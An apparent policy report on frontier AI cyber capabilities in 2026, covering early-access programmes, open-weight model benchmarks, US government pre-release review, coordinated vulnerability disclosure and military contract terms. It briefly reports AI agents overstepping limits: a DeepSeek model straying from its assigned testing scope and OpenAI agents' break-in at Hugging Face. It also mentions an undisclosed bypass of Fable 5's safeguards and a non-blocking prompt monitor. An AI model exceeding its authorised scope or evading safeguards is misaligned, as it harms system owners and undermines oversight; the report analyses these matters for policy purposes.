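Organisations without early access seem to have missed a measurable benefit. A post quoted in Mediafax's *Modelele AI chinezești aproape gratuite rivalizează cu cele americane de top* summarises a paper on 13 large American firms in Glasswing. After getting Mythos, they disclosed about 120% more flaws than expected based on a comparison with Chinese firms, but only about 40% more based on a comparison with large firms outside China. The lower estimate is more believable because it compares more similar firms. Even that may overstate the effect, since the firms Anthropic picked may have been about to step up their security work anyway.

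Extending access to everyone who needs it is still a problem. Anthropic estimated in June that hundreds of thousands of organisations and individuals would probably need the most advanced tools. OpenAI said in November that "thousands" of security professionals took part in Daybreak.

OpenAI and Anthropic have also started to subsidise access or security help for some other organisations. OpenAI's *Daybreak* offers $1 billion in subsidised access over six months to local governments, infrastructure operators, community banks, nonprofits and open-source maintainers. In October, Anthropic (2026) began offering free scans to open-source projects and sending engineers to help protect the equipment that runs power grids and water systems. Anthropic admitted that Glasswing had not yet reduced cyber risk enough.

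Sending engineers may help a small utility more than credits would. An organisation with one IT manager can't do much with a free model if nobody has time to check its findings. The security requirements are also hardest for small applicants to meet, but loosening them would make stolen accounts more common. Access through a security firm avoids part of this problem, because the firm meets the requirements once for all its customers.

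Some researchers vetted for defensive work also complain that the limits on Blue leave them at a disadvantage against attackers who use open-weight models without safeguards. Whether they are right depends on how capable those models are.

### How far open-weight models lag

AISI estimated in July that leading open-weight models performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier. The gap had been 6 to 10 months through most of 2025.

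The lower figure comes from 70 short tasks, on which GLM-5.2, released in June, matched Claude Opus 4.6, which came out in February. CAISI separately reached the same conclusion in NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2*. The gap of about seven months comes from simulated networks, and AISI considers it weaker evidence because there were fewer scenarios.

Writing exploits is a harder test for open models. When AISI and CAISI ran Kimi K3 on ExploitBench in July, it scored 32.2%, against 76.2% for the leading American models. It never managed to run its own code, which the American models did for 20 of the 41 flaws. But Kimi K3's safeguards didn't block any of the offensive work, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. The institutes had to switch off the American models' filters to test them.

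In November, the testing company Vals found a much smaller gap. It had models try to break into two simulated company networks, and a DeepSeek model met 73% of the objectives, compared with 81% for GPT-6 Sol under Daybreak. The difference was larger in the harder scenario, where the models had to get from one company's network into another's. DeepSeek met 21 of 31 objectives there and GPT-6 Sol met 27. Each attempt cost $2 to $3 with DeepSeek and $17 to $46 with GPT-6 Sol, so an attacker could run DeepSeek several times for the same money.

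Open models did even better in a test by the security firm A Security, which planted flaws in web applications. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test* reports that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash found 93% of them per run, more than the closed models from Google, OpenAI and xAI. A Security didn't test Anthropic's models. DeepSeek also strayed from its assigned task more often than the others. That matters to a defender who has permission to test only certain systems, but hardly matters to a criminal.

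These results support the researchers' complaint about Blue, because once a free model can do a task, refusing to help a verified defender with it protects hardly anyone. They don't show that open models have caught up with the best closed ones. GPT-6 Sol is weaker than Astra and GPT-6 Cyber, and finding planted flaws in a website is easier than exploiting a browser.

Closed models have since improved again. AISI built a hardened company network called Zero Energy and planted no route for an attacker. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra took control of its research systems in every run they completed, while GPT-5.6 Sol always failed. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026), a typical successful run with GPT-6.2 Astra took 15 hours and cost $168. The network had automated protection but no staff responding to alarms, and a misconfigured router gave the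 models a better starting position than AISI had intended.

If the lag of 4 to 7 months still holds, open-weight models will match GPT-6 Astra around early 2027. They may take longer to match it in exploit writing, where the gap was widest in July.

People disagree about whether developers should publish such models. Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, argues that a defence that stops one attack can stop millions more. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* also quotes a critic, Papadatos, who thinks this is overstated because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, faster than a hospital can adapt. Hugging Face itself shows how useful an open model can be to a capable security team, but most hospitals don't have such a team. They would benefit most from the months before an open model catches up if a supplier or security firm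 did the defensive work for them.

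## Government review before release

Since June 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic have had to consider the views of the US government as well as their own safety staff before releasing their strongest models. Federal testing is formally voluntary, but the government also has binding powers and used one of them, export control, to make Anthropic withdraw two models. State and European laws also bind developers, but they mainly require companies to publish their safety policies and report serious incidents.

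### The executive order of 2 June

Voluntary testing began before the order. OpenAI and Anthropic agreed in 2024 to let CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, examine new models. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI had made similar agreements by June 2026, according to *Trump's new executive order wants AI companies to voluntarily submit models* (The Decoder). CAISI looks mainly for national security risks, such as cyber and biological risks (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026).

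President Trump's order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, gave federal agencies 60 days to build a more formal process, including classified tests of hacking ability. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which runs American signals intelligence, decides whether a model is capable enough to be a "covered frontier model". The developer can then give the government access for up to 30 days, and they can jointly choose which trusted partners get the model early.

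The order puts the 30 days before the developer releases the model to other trusted partners, though several news reports described them as coming before public release. Those partners are the defenders who are supposed to benefit from early access, so they would wait too. If the government took its full 30 days and the partners then spent a month fixing flaws, the public would get the model after two months.

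The White House had postponed a signing ceremony in May over fears that the order would hurt American competitiveness, and it cut the review period from 90 days to 30, according to Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*. The final order rules out any mandatory licence or approval and doesn't set out what happens if a model does badly in the tests.

### The directive of 12 June

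Ten days later, the government restricted two models that were already on sale. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to selected partners on 9 June. At 5:21 p.m. Washington time on 12 June, it received an export-control directive barring foreign nationals, including its own employees, from using either model in the United States or abroad. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality quickly, so it switched both models off worldwide.

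Export controls restrict which goods and technology companies may supply to foreigners. The US government had not been known to use them this way before, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig.

In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic complained that the letter gave no details of the security concern. Officials had told the company verbally about a way around Fable 5's safeguards, which turned out to be the technique Amazon's researchers had reported. It objected that applying the same standard to everyone would stop nearly all new releases. Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wants a process set by statute and based on technical facts.

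Anthropic had a large commercial stake in the dispute, but at least one outside expert agreed with the company. Alex Stamos, a former Facebook security chief who now works for an AI security company, reviewed an analysis of Amazon's research and told reporters that "pretty much nobody in the cybersecurity industry" saw a factual basis for the government's action, according to AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026).

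The bypass may not have been the only reason. Matthew Ferren, a former Defense Department cyber strategist, writes in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is Losing the AI Credibility War* that officials were reportedly also worried about outsiders gaining access to restricted models. A better filter on Fable 5 would not have prevented that access.

The directive also showed a limit of testing before release. The US government and the UK's AISI had helped test Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before launch. Either the testers missed the bypass or they didn't consider it serious. More testing might have found it, but some bypasses will always turn up later. In June the government had no published rule for deciding which bypasses justify a recall.

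### Two limited releases on 26 June

Two weeks after the directive, the Commerce Department let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to "a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers" (Fortune, 2026). Fable 5 remained unavailable, although it had much stronger safeguards. This decision has some logic, because Anthropic controls the risk from Mythos mainly by choosing its users, whereas Fable 5 depends on filters that the government had doubts about.

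On the same day, OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 Sol to about 20 customers. Two White House offices, one responsible for cybersecurity and the other for science policy, had asked it to limit the launch, though no directive required it to. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) describes this as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch. A source told Axios that the reason for the request was the model's "Mythos-like" capability. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick also wanted to be sure that every relevant part of the government had tested and approved the model.

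The government stepped in even though GPT-5.6 Sol was below OpenAI's Critical level, the level of ability for which the company reserves its strictest safeguards. In tests on the Chromium and Firefox browsers, the model found flaws and some components of an exploit, but it didn't build a complete working attack by itself.

It is unclear who chose the customers. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) describes them as trusted partners "whose participation has been shared with the government". AsiaOne's report describes them as customers the administration had approved. OpenAI's wording could mean only that it sent officials a list, while AsiaOne's would mean that the government could veto individual companies.

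OpenAI argued that this kind of process shouldn't become the default because it keeps the best tools from defenders and foreign partners. It complied because it thought complying was the quickest way to a general release. Axios' source said OpenAI had been working with officials on the launch since before the action against Anthropic, so fear of a similar directive can't fully explain its cooperation. But after 12 June, OpenAI knew what the government could do to a company that released a model officials distrusted.

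### How the restrictions ended

The government lifted the controls on both Anthropic models on 30 June. In a letter quoted by 9to5Mac, Lutnick told Anthropic that it no longer needed an export licence. The company had agreed to look for and fix security risks in the models, to work with the government on procedures for future releases, and to report malicious activity.

Anthropic's commitments are more specific. When a model is a significant advance in an area relevant to national security, Anthropic will give government testers access to the model and its safeguards before broad release, and its staff will work alongside them. It will also notify officials quickly of serious jailbreaks and provide computing power for government research. Anthropic describes these commitments as a mixture of existing practice and new proposals. It published them as the government was lifting a ban on its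 best products, so it is hard to call them entirely voluntary.

CAISI tested Fable 5's launch safeguards and the improved ones. Anthropic says CAISI's researchers agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". If that account is accurate, the case for withdrawing the model looks weaker.

OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol to the public on 9 July, after the administration approved it, according to Quartz (2026). The day before, an anonymous source had disclosed the approval, but American officials had not confirmed it (Politis, *OpenAI to Launch GPT-5.6 on Thursday After US-Requested Delay*). Altman called the process "very productive" in an interview quoted in Axios' *Inside the alternative playbook to AI regulation* (2026), and expected to improve it next time. Neither he nor the government explained what the model had to do to pass.

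### The secret framework and GPT-6 Astra

The agencies finished the voluntary framework by their deadline of 1 August. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had commented on a draft, according to Semafor. But the White House would not say what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it, as Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done*.

The White House's testing framework was still secret in September. Neither the government nor the companies have to publish the results of a review, or even admit that one took place, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

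The government reviewed Astra, which OpenAI released on 3 September. Altman confirmed the review in Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026) and said the process was voluntary, adding, "But we of course did it." OpenAI's 1 September post on Astra and its *Safety overview* (2026) two days later describe the company's own tests at length but don't mention the government's. Outsiders therefore don't know how long the review took or whether officials asked for changes. Companies don't have to disclose a review, so the government may have reviewed a later model even if its developer doesn't say so.

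Some of this secrecy is reasonable. If the NSA published its test tasks, developers could train on them, and foreign governments might learn which flaws it knows about. But the White House could publish the review procedure, including who makes the decision, how long they have and what happens after a bad result, without revealing the tests. The Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group, has asked it to release the framework.

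### State and European duties

Developers have firmer duties under state and European law. "New York RAISE Act" (The Paypers, November 2026) and "Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI" (Morrison Foerster, July 2026) describe the main state requirements.

| Law | Takes effect | Main duties for large developers |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | January 2026 | Publish a safety framework, report incidents within 15 days and protect whistleblowers |
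| New York's RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | Publish a safety framework and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois' SB 315 | Start of 2027 | Undergo an independent audit every year from 2028 |
| EU AI Act | August 2025 for general models | Assess and reduce "systemic" risks from the most capable models |

The New York law covers developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and sets a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation. That is a small sum for such a company, so bad publicity may be the stronger incentive. The EU's Code of Practice, which developers can choose whether to sign, gives them a detailed way to meet their binding duties under the AI Act.

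A reporting deadline helps only once a developer knows that something has gone wrong. OpenAI discovered its agents' break-in at Hugging Face a week after it ended, so even a 72-hour deadline would presumably have started only then.

Audits could do more, depending on what auditors are allowed to see. For example, they could check whether a company's safety committee reviews the models it is supposed to, which outsiders currently can't verify.

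### OpenAI's cyber-offence tiers

OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet the Californian and European requirements. It covers risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property damage or losses from a single incident. That financial threshold is at least a hundred times lower than the one in the company's older Preparedness Framework.

The framework sorts models into three tiers for cyber offence.

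| Tier | What the model can do | Nearest Preparedness level |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Give help equivalent to public sources, or material technical help with known methods of attack | Below High |
| 2 | Greatly help small organisations by removing bottlenecks to larger-scale attacks, for instance by automating them from end to end | High |
| 3 | Find and exploit zero-days in many hardened critical systems without human help, or devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets | Critical |

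The wording of Tier 3 is almost identical to that of the Critical level, so Astra presumably belongs there. For the legal document, OpenAI defined severe harm as $1 billion in damage rather than hundreds of billions, but it hardly changed the abilities it treats as dangerous. A model well short of Tier 3 might therefore be able to help cause $1 billion in damage.

Ordinary cybercrime still falls mostly outside the definition, because the harm has to come from one incident. If a gang used a model to break into 50 firms a month, and each breach cost $6 million, the average IBM found, the total would pass $1 billion after four months. But that total would come from 200 separate incidents, each far below the threshold.

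No tier automatically prevents a release. OpenAI won't deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds "acceptable levels", but it decides what is acceptable. The law mainly requires OpenAI to document why it considers a model's risks acceptable and what might invalidate that reasoning. OpenAI promises to reassess the framework every year and to publish important changes, with reasons, within 30 days. California also requires developers to follow the frameworks they publish, so breaking these promises could have legal consequences.

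### Three proposals in Congress

"The strongest AI bills yet" (Transformer, December 2026) describes three major proposals from members of Congress for regulating frontier AI: Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act and the SAFE AI Act, which is still a discussion draft. None had become law by 4 December 2026. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could evaluate models and block dangerous ones, and none would override stronger state laws.

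The MONITOR Act would require approval before the release of an advanced model, a requirement the June order expressly rules out. The SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against other people. The liability rule seems to fit the Hugging Face break-in, where intent would be hard to prove. But most of the draft act's measures would take 18 months to start.

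On the day of the June order, OpenAI called for mandatory testing by CAISI. The Decoder suggests that OpenAI has commercial as well as safety reasons, since large companies can more easily afford such reviews and the rules might keep cheap Chinese models out of the American market.

### The benefit and the cost of waiting

The best reason for government review is that a developer shouldn't be the only judge of a product it wants to sell. The NSA also has classified intelligence that developers lack. Delaying a release can give defenders time to repair software before attackers get the model, if defenders have access in the meantime. In June and July, access to GPT-5.6 Sol was restricted for the 13 days before its public release, starting with about 20 organisations. They could have found many flaws in that time but probably couldn't have fixed most of them.

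Ferren worries more about the time defenders lose. He cites estimates that the leading Chinese models are roughly three to eight months behind the best American ones, and wants defenders to use that period to repair as much as they can. Fable 5 was unavailable for 19 days, or 8% to 21% of that lead. A full 30-day review would use up 12% to 33% of it.

These percentages overstate the loss, since defenders still had other models and government testing can overlap with the developer's own. The loss also depends on where attackers get their tools. Each day of delay in the United States shortens defenders' head start over attackers who are waiting for a Chinese model, but it also holds back attackers who plan to jailbreak the American one.

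Delaying a public release is therefore easier to justify than delaying access for vetted defenders. Under the June order, the government can have the model for up to 30 days before even trusted partners get it. It would be better to let a few well-protected partners start when the government's testers do.

Ferren would go further and give the tools to as many defenders as possible, even if some attackers got them too. That works for organisations that can install patches quickly, but a hospital that can't would face better-equipped attackers until its systems were patched.

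His case for transparent and consistent decisions is stronger, because developers can't build safeguards to a standard they haven't seen. Trahan complained in June that the administration was choosing who got new models company by company, with "No law. No process. No oversight." Unpredictable recalls could also discourage researchers from reporting jailbreaks, if they think a minor finding might take a product away from millions of people. The jailbreak severity scale that Anthropic is drafting with other companies could help if the government agreed in advance which scores would justify a recall.

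### Allies cut off without notice

The directive made no exception for friendly countries. British users lost access to Fable 5 even though a British government institute had helped test its safeguards. The ban would have allowed an American criminal to keep using the model but not a carefully vetted foreign bank.

Foreign defenders also waited longer for access. Mythos 5 returned on 26 June to a set of American organisations. Four days later, Anthropic was still negotiating with the government over access for Glasswing's international members.

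Canadian Prime Minister Mark Carney reportedly warned other leaders at the G7 summit that the ban showed the danger of relying on American models. Ferren argues that allies won't adopt American AI if the US government can cut off access without warning. Allies can instead use Chinese open-weight models, which no government can switch off.

An emergency order could still be necessary if someone found a dangerous bypass, because giving every user several days' notice would also give attackers time to use it. The government could instead exempt partners it has already vetted, including foreign ones, so that a power company in Canada doesn't lose its defensive tools because of a flaw in a public product's filters.

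## Handling the vulnerabilities that models find

A developer that searches software with a strong model can quickly find thousands of flaws in programs that other people maintain, and attackers would want the same list. Security researchers normally use coordinated disclosure, in which the finder tells the software's maker privately and gives it time to fix the flaw before publishing the details.

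### One flaw from discovery to publication

Claude Mythos Preview found a flaw in wolfSSL, a cryptography library used by billions of devices. It built an exploit that would let an attacker forge the certificates browsers use to check that a website is genuine. A fake bank site could then look exactly like the real one. Anthropic's progress report *Project Glasswing* (22 May 2026) explains how the company handles such findings in open-source software.

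Anthropic or an outside security firm first reproduces the flaw to confirm it is real, and rates its severity again because the model's rating may be too high. They check that nobody has already fixed the flaw, then send a detailed report to the maintainers, who look after the program's code and are often volunteers. The maintainers write, test and release a patch, which users then have to install.

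By convention, the finder publishes the details 90 days after discovering the flaw, or about 45 days after a patch if one comes sooner. The 90-day deadline pressures software makers who might otherwise ignore a report. The 45 days give users time to install the patch, since attackers can often work out the flaw by comparing the old code with the new. By May, wolfSSL had a patch, but Anthropic was still holding back its full analysis.

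Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* covers vulnerabilities in open-source software and in closed-source software that the company has permission to study. OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025) covers vulnerabilities in both kinds, including those that staff come across while using another company's product.

### More findings than people can check

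By 22 May, about six weeks after Project Glasswing began, its roughly 50 partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity vulnerabilities in their own software. Anthropic did not say how many of these the partners had confirmed or fixed in total. Cloudflare found 2,000 flaws, 400 of them high or critical severity, and considered the model's false-alarm rate better than human testers'.

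Anthropic published fuller figures for its own search of more than 1,000 open-source projects.

| High- or critical-severity flaws in open-source software, 22 May 2026 | Number |
|---|---|
| Estimated by Mythos Preview | 6,202 |
| Checked by people | 1,752 |
| Confirmed as real | 1,587 |
| Confirmed as high or critical | 1,094 |
| Reported to maintainers | 530 |
| Patched | 75 |

People had checked only 28% of the findings. The 530 reports include 175 flaws that nobody had checked, because some maintainers asked to receive findings immediately.

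Anthropic said the number of patches was small because most of the 90-day periods had not yet ended, some maintainers fix flaws without announcing it, and the maintainers were already overloaded. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier (2026) called the data "fishy" and objected that Anthropic was asking readers to trust it without seeing the details.

Later figures make the timing explanation less convincing. By 22 May, Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws of all severities, of which 97 had confirmed patches, according to the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body. By 2 November, Anthropic had reported 5,087 flaws in 680 projects and knew of 629 patches (Anthropic, 2026). The share with a known patch doubled from 6% to 12%, but the number without one tripled to 4,458. Between those dates, Anthropic reported about 21 flaws a day and learned of about three patches a day.

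By late August, the 90-day period had ended for every flaw reported by 22 May. Even if all 629 patches were for those early reports, at least 967 of the flaws still had no known patch in November. Unannounced fixes would reduce that number, but the backlog is growing.

Companies that own the affected code fix it much faster because they can change it without waiting for a volunteer. Mozilla fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150 while testing Mythos Preview. Customers of Claude Security, Anthropic's scanning product, patched more than 2,100 flaws in its first three weeks using Claude Opus 4.7, a weaker model than Mythos Preview.

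OpenAI's findings could put similar pressure on maintainers. OpenAI reported in August that GPT-5.6-Cyber had found more than 400 privilege-escalation flaws in one popular operating-system kernel. Fixing one a day would take its maintainers more than a year. The model also found three critical flaws in a database and at least five flaws in a mobile operating system. OpenAI was still working with the software's makers to fix these. Google had already fixed a serious flaw that the model found in Chrome's V8 engine.

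### When the deadline passes without a patch

If a developer publishes an unpatched flaw after 90 days, it lets attackers exploit the flaw before a fix is available. But if it keeps extending the deadline, software makers have less reason to hurry, and users don't learn that they need other protection.

In June, the security company VulnCheck counted ten of Anthropic's findings that were still unpublished after their disclosure period had ended, and another 168 whose period would end within 30 days. It also argued that Anthropic's policy was contradictory about when the company would publish. By November, Anthropic said on its public dashboard that it was giving details there of flaws whose disclosure period had ended.

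A fixed deadline works well when a maintainer has one report, but it makes less sense for someone who receives 50 on the same day. The developer could instead agree a schedule with each project that puts the most dangerous flaws first, and publish the number of overdue reports. Outsiders could then tell whether the developer was giving maintainers a reasonable extension or had stopped enforcing its deadlines.

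### Reporting everything or only what maintainers can fix

Some maintainers have asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly because they need time to design patches. Patching a high- or critical-severity flaw takes two weeks on average. Maintainers were already receiving many worthless AI-generated reports from other people, so they also have to spend time working out which reports to believe.

Sending maintainers every finding immediately would add to this problem. If the error rates in Anthropic's checked sample held for all 6,202 findings, about 580 would be false and another 1,750 would be real but less serious than the model had rated them. Maintainers would have to sort through these to find the urgent flaws.

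Holding reports back is risky too. In May, Anthropic had not yet reported 827 confirmed high- or critical-severity flaws. Someone else could find and exploit them before the maintainers knew they existed, and anyone who stole Anthropic's list would have hundreds of unpatched targets.

Anthropic reports the most serious flaws first and sends unchecked findings only to maintainers who ask for them, which is a sensible compromise. Sending fewer reports is easiest to justify for minor flaws. Maintainers should hear about critical flaws quickly, even if the patch has to wait, because users may be able to turn off the affected feature in the meantime.

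### Patches and paid help

A developer can also send a proposed patch with each report. Anthropic said in June that many Glasswing partners were using Mythos Preview to write patches, and that it was discussing with other organisations how to review and patch far more flaws in open-source software.

A good patch saves the maintainer the work of designing one, but the maintainer still has to understand and test any proposed patch, because a bad one can break a feature that other programs depend on or stop one version of an attack without fixing the underlying flaw. Developers could show how much their patches help by publishing how many maintainers accept unchanged and how many they rewrite.

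Funding can cover some of the time this takes. Anthropic is supporting Alpha-Omega, an open-source security project that helps maintainers sort and process reports. Paying maintainers directly would let some volunteers work on security during the day instead of in the evenings. It would help less where only one or two people understand the code, since new staff would need months to learn it. Funding a person's time seems better than paying for each patch, which could encourage people to split one repair into several.

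### Sharing findings with governments

Governments can use early information about flaws to protect their own systems and warn others. The Next Web's *Project Glasswing partners can now share Mythos findings beyond the programme* reports that the Pentagon was using Mythos to find and patch flaws across the US government. Financial regulators had also been pressing for access to the findings, because a regulator that knows about a flaw can warn every bank it supervises.

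An intelligence agency may want to keep a flaw secret so it can use it to spy on others. The US government weighs such decisions in an internal review called the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, and it rarely explains individual results. Keeping a flaw secret can lead to serious harm. The NotPetya malware of 2017, for example, spread partly through an exploit that, by most accounts, hackers had stolen from the NSA.

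A developer can limit this risk by telling the software's maker no later than it tells any government, and by refusing to extend the deadline at an agency's request. The agency would still get a warning, but could not count on the flaw staying unpatched. This approach is hard to apply to a flaw in an encryption algorithm, which may have thousands of users and no single maker.

### The withdrawal of HAWK

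The flaw in wolfSSL was a programming mistake, so its maintainers could correct the code. If an algorithm's mathematics is weak, even a perfectly written program is vulnerable, and everyone who uses the algorithm has to switch to another.

Claude Mythos Preview found such a weakness in HAWK, a method for digital signatures, which let a computer check who sent a message. HAWK was a candidate in a contest run by NIST, the US standards agency, to find signature schemes that resist quantum computers, and it had survived two years of expert review.

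According to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), a researcher had several Mythos agents look for an attack on HAWK, though the researcher was not an expert in that kind of cryptography. Earlier research had shown that a certain symmetry in HAWK's mathematical structure would allow an attack if someone could find it efficiently. One agent dismissed the idea as infeasible, but another found a way to make it work. Finding, developing and verifying the attack took about 60 hours and cost roughly $100,000.

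The attack cut the expected work of recovering a key for HAWK's smallest version from 2^64 to 2^38 steps, a factor of about 67 million. Larger keys remained impractical to break, but HAWK would have needed keys twice as long to regain its intended security. Anthropic told the designers in June and published the attack on 28 July. The designers withdrew HAWK the next day because the possible fixes would have made it too large or slow to compete, according to ITWeb's *The lock that will always be broken*.

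Disclosure was easy in this case because no product used HAWK. The attack was also easy to confirm because, as *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) explains, anyone can run the code and see whether it recovers keys.

Anthropic's other result that day was much harder to check. Mythos had found a faster attack on a version of the widely used AES cipher, weakened from the usual 10 rounds of scrambling to 7. The attack is far from practical. Mythos took a week to find it, but two researchers needed nearly a month to become confident that it was correct. A computer-checked proof can help with such results, but an expert still has to check that it proves the right statement. Confirming findings could therefore become a bottleneck in cryptography as well.

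### Weaknesses in cryptography already in use

On 5 December, Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI about a more difficult case. While testing unreleased models, researchers at the two companies had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies said the weaknesses were not an immediate threat and did not affect NIST's post-quantum standards, algorithms designed to withstand quantum computers. They had told the US government, restricted access to the findings, and decided not to publish their methods.

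Replacing an algorithm takes far longer than 90 days. An organisation first has to find everywhere it uses the algorithm, and it may be unable to update some of its equipment. Both ends of a connection must support the replacement. Even then, someone who recorded old encrypted traffic might be able to read it. Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, reports that the US government has moved the deadline for its own systems from 2035 to 2030. Anthropic and OpenAI now plan to finish by the first half of 2027.

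More than 20 cryptographers formed the Cryptography Incident Review Group in late November. Zvi's *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography* quotes the group's advice to design systems that can switch algorithms quickly and to combine schemes based on different mathematics, so that an attacker would have to break both.

The group came together to assess a separate set of Anthropic papers, which were published on 30 November. One described a quantum attack on the mathematics behind two of the new standards, but the attack beat existing methods only for keys far larger than anyone uses. Two days later, the NSA called for a faster move to post-quantum cryptography, and Otto's report linked that call to the papers. The joint statement clarified that the government was referring to the unpublished weaknesses.

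By then, rumours had done some damage. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that cryptocurrencies plunged that week and that even security experts struggled to judge the threat. Knodel (2026) thinks commentators should have waited for Anthropic's papers before reacting, as she explains in *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test*. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, puts more of the blame on secrecy. According to CryptoPotato's *Vitalik Buterin Calls for Better Disclosure of Cryptographic Advances*, he wants researchers to at least name the affected algorithms and explain the scale of the problem when a discovery is too dangerous to publish.

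Naming the algorithms would let defenders replace the weakest systems first. It would also tell attackers where to look, which matters more now that someone can find a new attack with $100,000 of computing. But the names may not stay secret. Google and Mozilla announced on 3 December that they would move away from P-256, a widely used encryption standard, so a well-informed attacker may already suspect that it is affected. A small company that doesn't follow such news has only a general warning.

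### The reported request for a pause

The NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to suspend their cryptography research, according to a New York Times report cited in AFP's *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026). The agency did not immediately respond to AFP's questions.

*The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) also reports that the Trump administration asked for a pause and that the companies had been discussing the problem with the administration since the summer. The companies had not broken the encryption but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. Intelligence officials feared that China might steal the work. It is unclear whether every company paused, and the joint statement suggests that Anthropic and OpenAI are still testing.

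The statement cites Shafi Goldwasser, who won the Turing Award for work on the foundations of cryptography. In *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, Goldwasser (2026) supports careful disclosure of discoveries that threaten systems in use, especially when defenders need time to respond, but opposes slowing the research itself. She argues that people trust an encryption method because many experts have tried and failed to break it, and that nobody can assume new mathematics will stay inside one country or a few AI companies. Goldwasser has a commercial interest because she co-founded a company that sells encryption products, but her argument doesn't depend on it.

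An American pause would not stop a foreign laboratory from making the same discovery, and it would delay the warning to defenders, who may need years to act on it. The NSA's fear of theft is still reasonable, since outsiders gained access to Mythos Preview within weeks of its launch. A finished attack would be much more useful to a thief than the knowledge that a weakness exists.

The companies could therefore keep looking for weaknesses without building attacks on the key sizes people use. A demonstration on small keys can be enough to confirm a flaw, as it was for HAWK, although someone who stole the method might be able to scale it up. The review group also wants AI companies to share which systems resisted their models and how much effort they spent on each. That would help defenders choose replacements without showing anyone how to break the old algorithms.

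## Agreeing terms with military and intelligence customers

The NSA helps decide which AI models the government reviews before release, and it has reportedly used one model, Claude Mythos, for offensive operations. Developers' ordinary usage policies forbid breaking into a network without its owner's permission, so a developer that wants a customer that runs such operations has to write different terms.

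### What the contract settles

A contract with a military or intelligence agency lists the permitted uses and sets out who decides whether a use is lawful. It also settles whether the developer can see or stop a use, which safeguards the developer removes, and what happens if the two sides disagree.

If a contract allows "all lawful purposes", the agency's lawyers are the first to judge what is lawful. Much of the work is secret, so a court may never review their judgement. A contract that names forbidden uses gives the developer more say, but the developer can act on a breach only if it finds out about it.

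Anthropic had almost no way to find out how the Pentagon was using its models. Since March 2025, the Pentagon has used Claude Gov, a set of models for national security customers, through partner platforms such as Palantir's. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes an arrangement in which Anthropic can't read the Pentagon's prompts, and can't change a model or shut it down once it is in place. A monitor gives each prompt a risk score, but it can't block anything and Anthropic can't see the scores.

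Anthropic's usage policy for the Pentagon also had fewer restrictions than its public one. By January 2026 it allowed offensive cyber operations and foreign intelligence analysis. It still banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, meaning weapons that kill without a person in control. Anthropic relied on the Pentagon to comply with both bans.

### How the dispute began

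For about two years, US defence and intelligence agencies used Claude with no recorded complaint about these limits. In July 2025, the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. That autumn, while discussing putting Claude on its AI platform, GenAI.mil, the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept the bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

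Anthropic explained both bans in its *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth* (2026). It argued that current models are too unreliable for fully autonomous weapons and that mass domestic surveillance violates fundamental rights. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had also told the Pentagon that existing law wasn't written for the surveillance that AI makes possible.

The Pentagon objected to a supplier setting any limits beyond the law. On 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause in every Pentagon contract for AI services. At a meeting on 24 February, he called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but said no supplier would hold a veto over the department. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would treat it as a danger to national security by declaring it a supply-chain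 risk, or he might treat it as essential and use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions.

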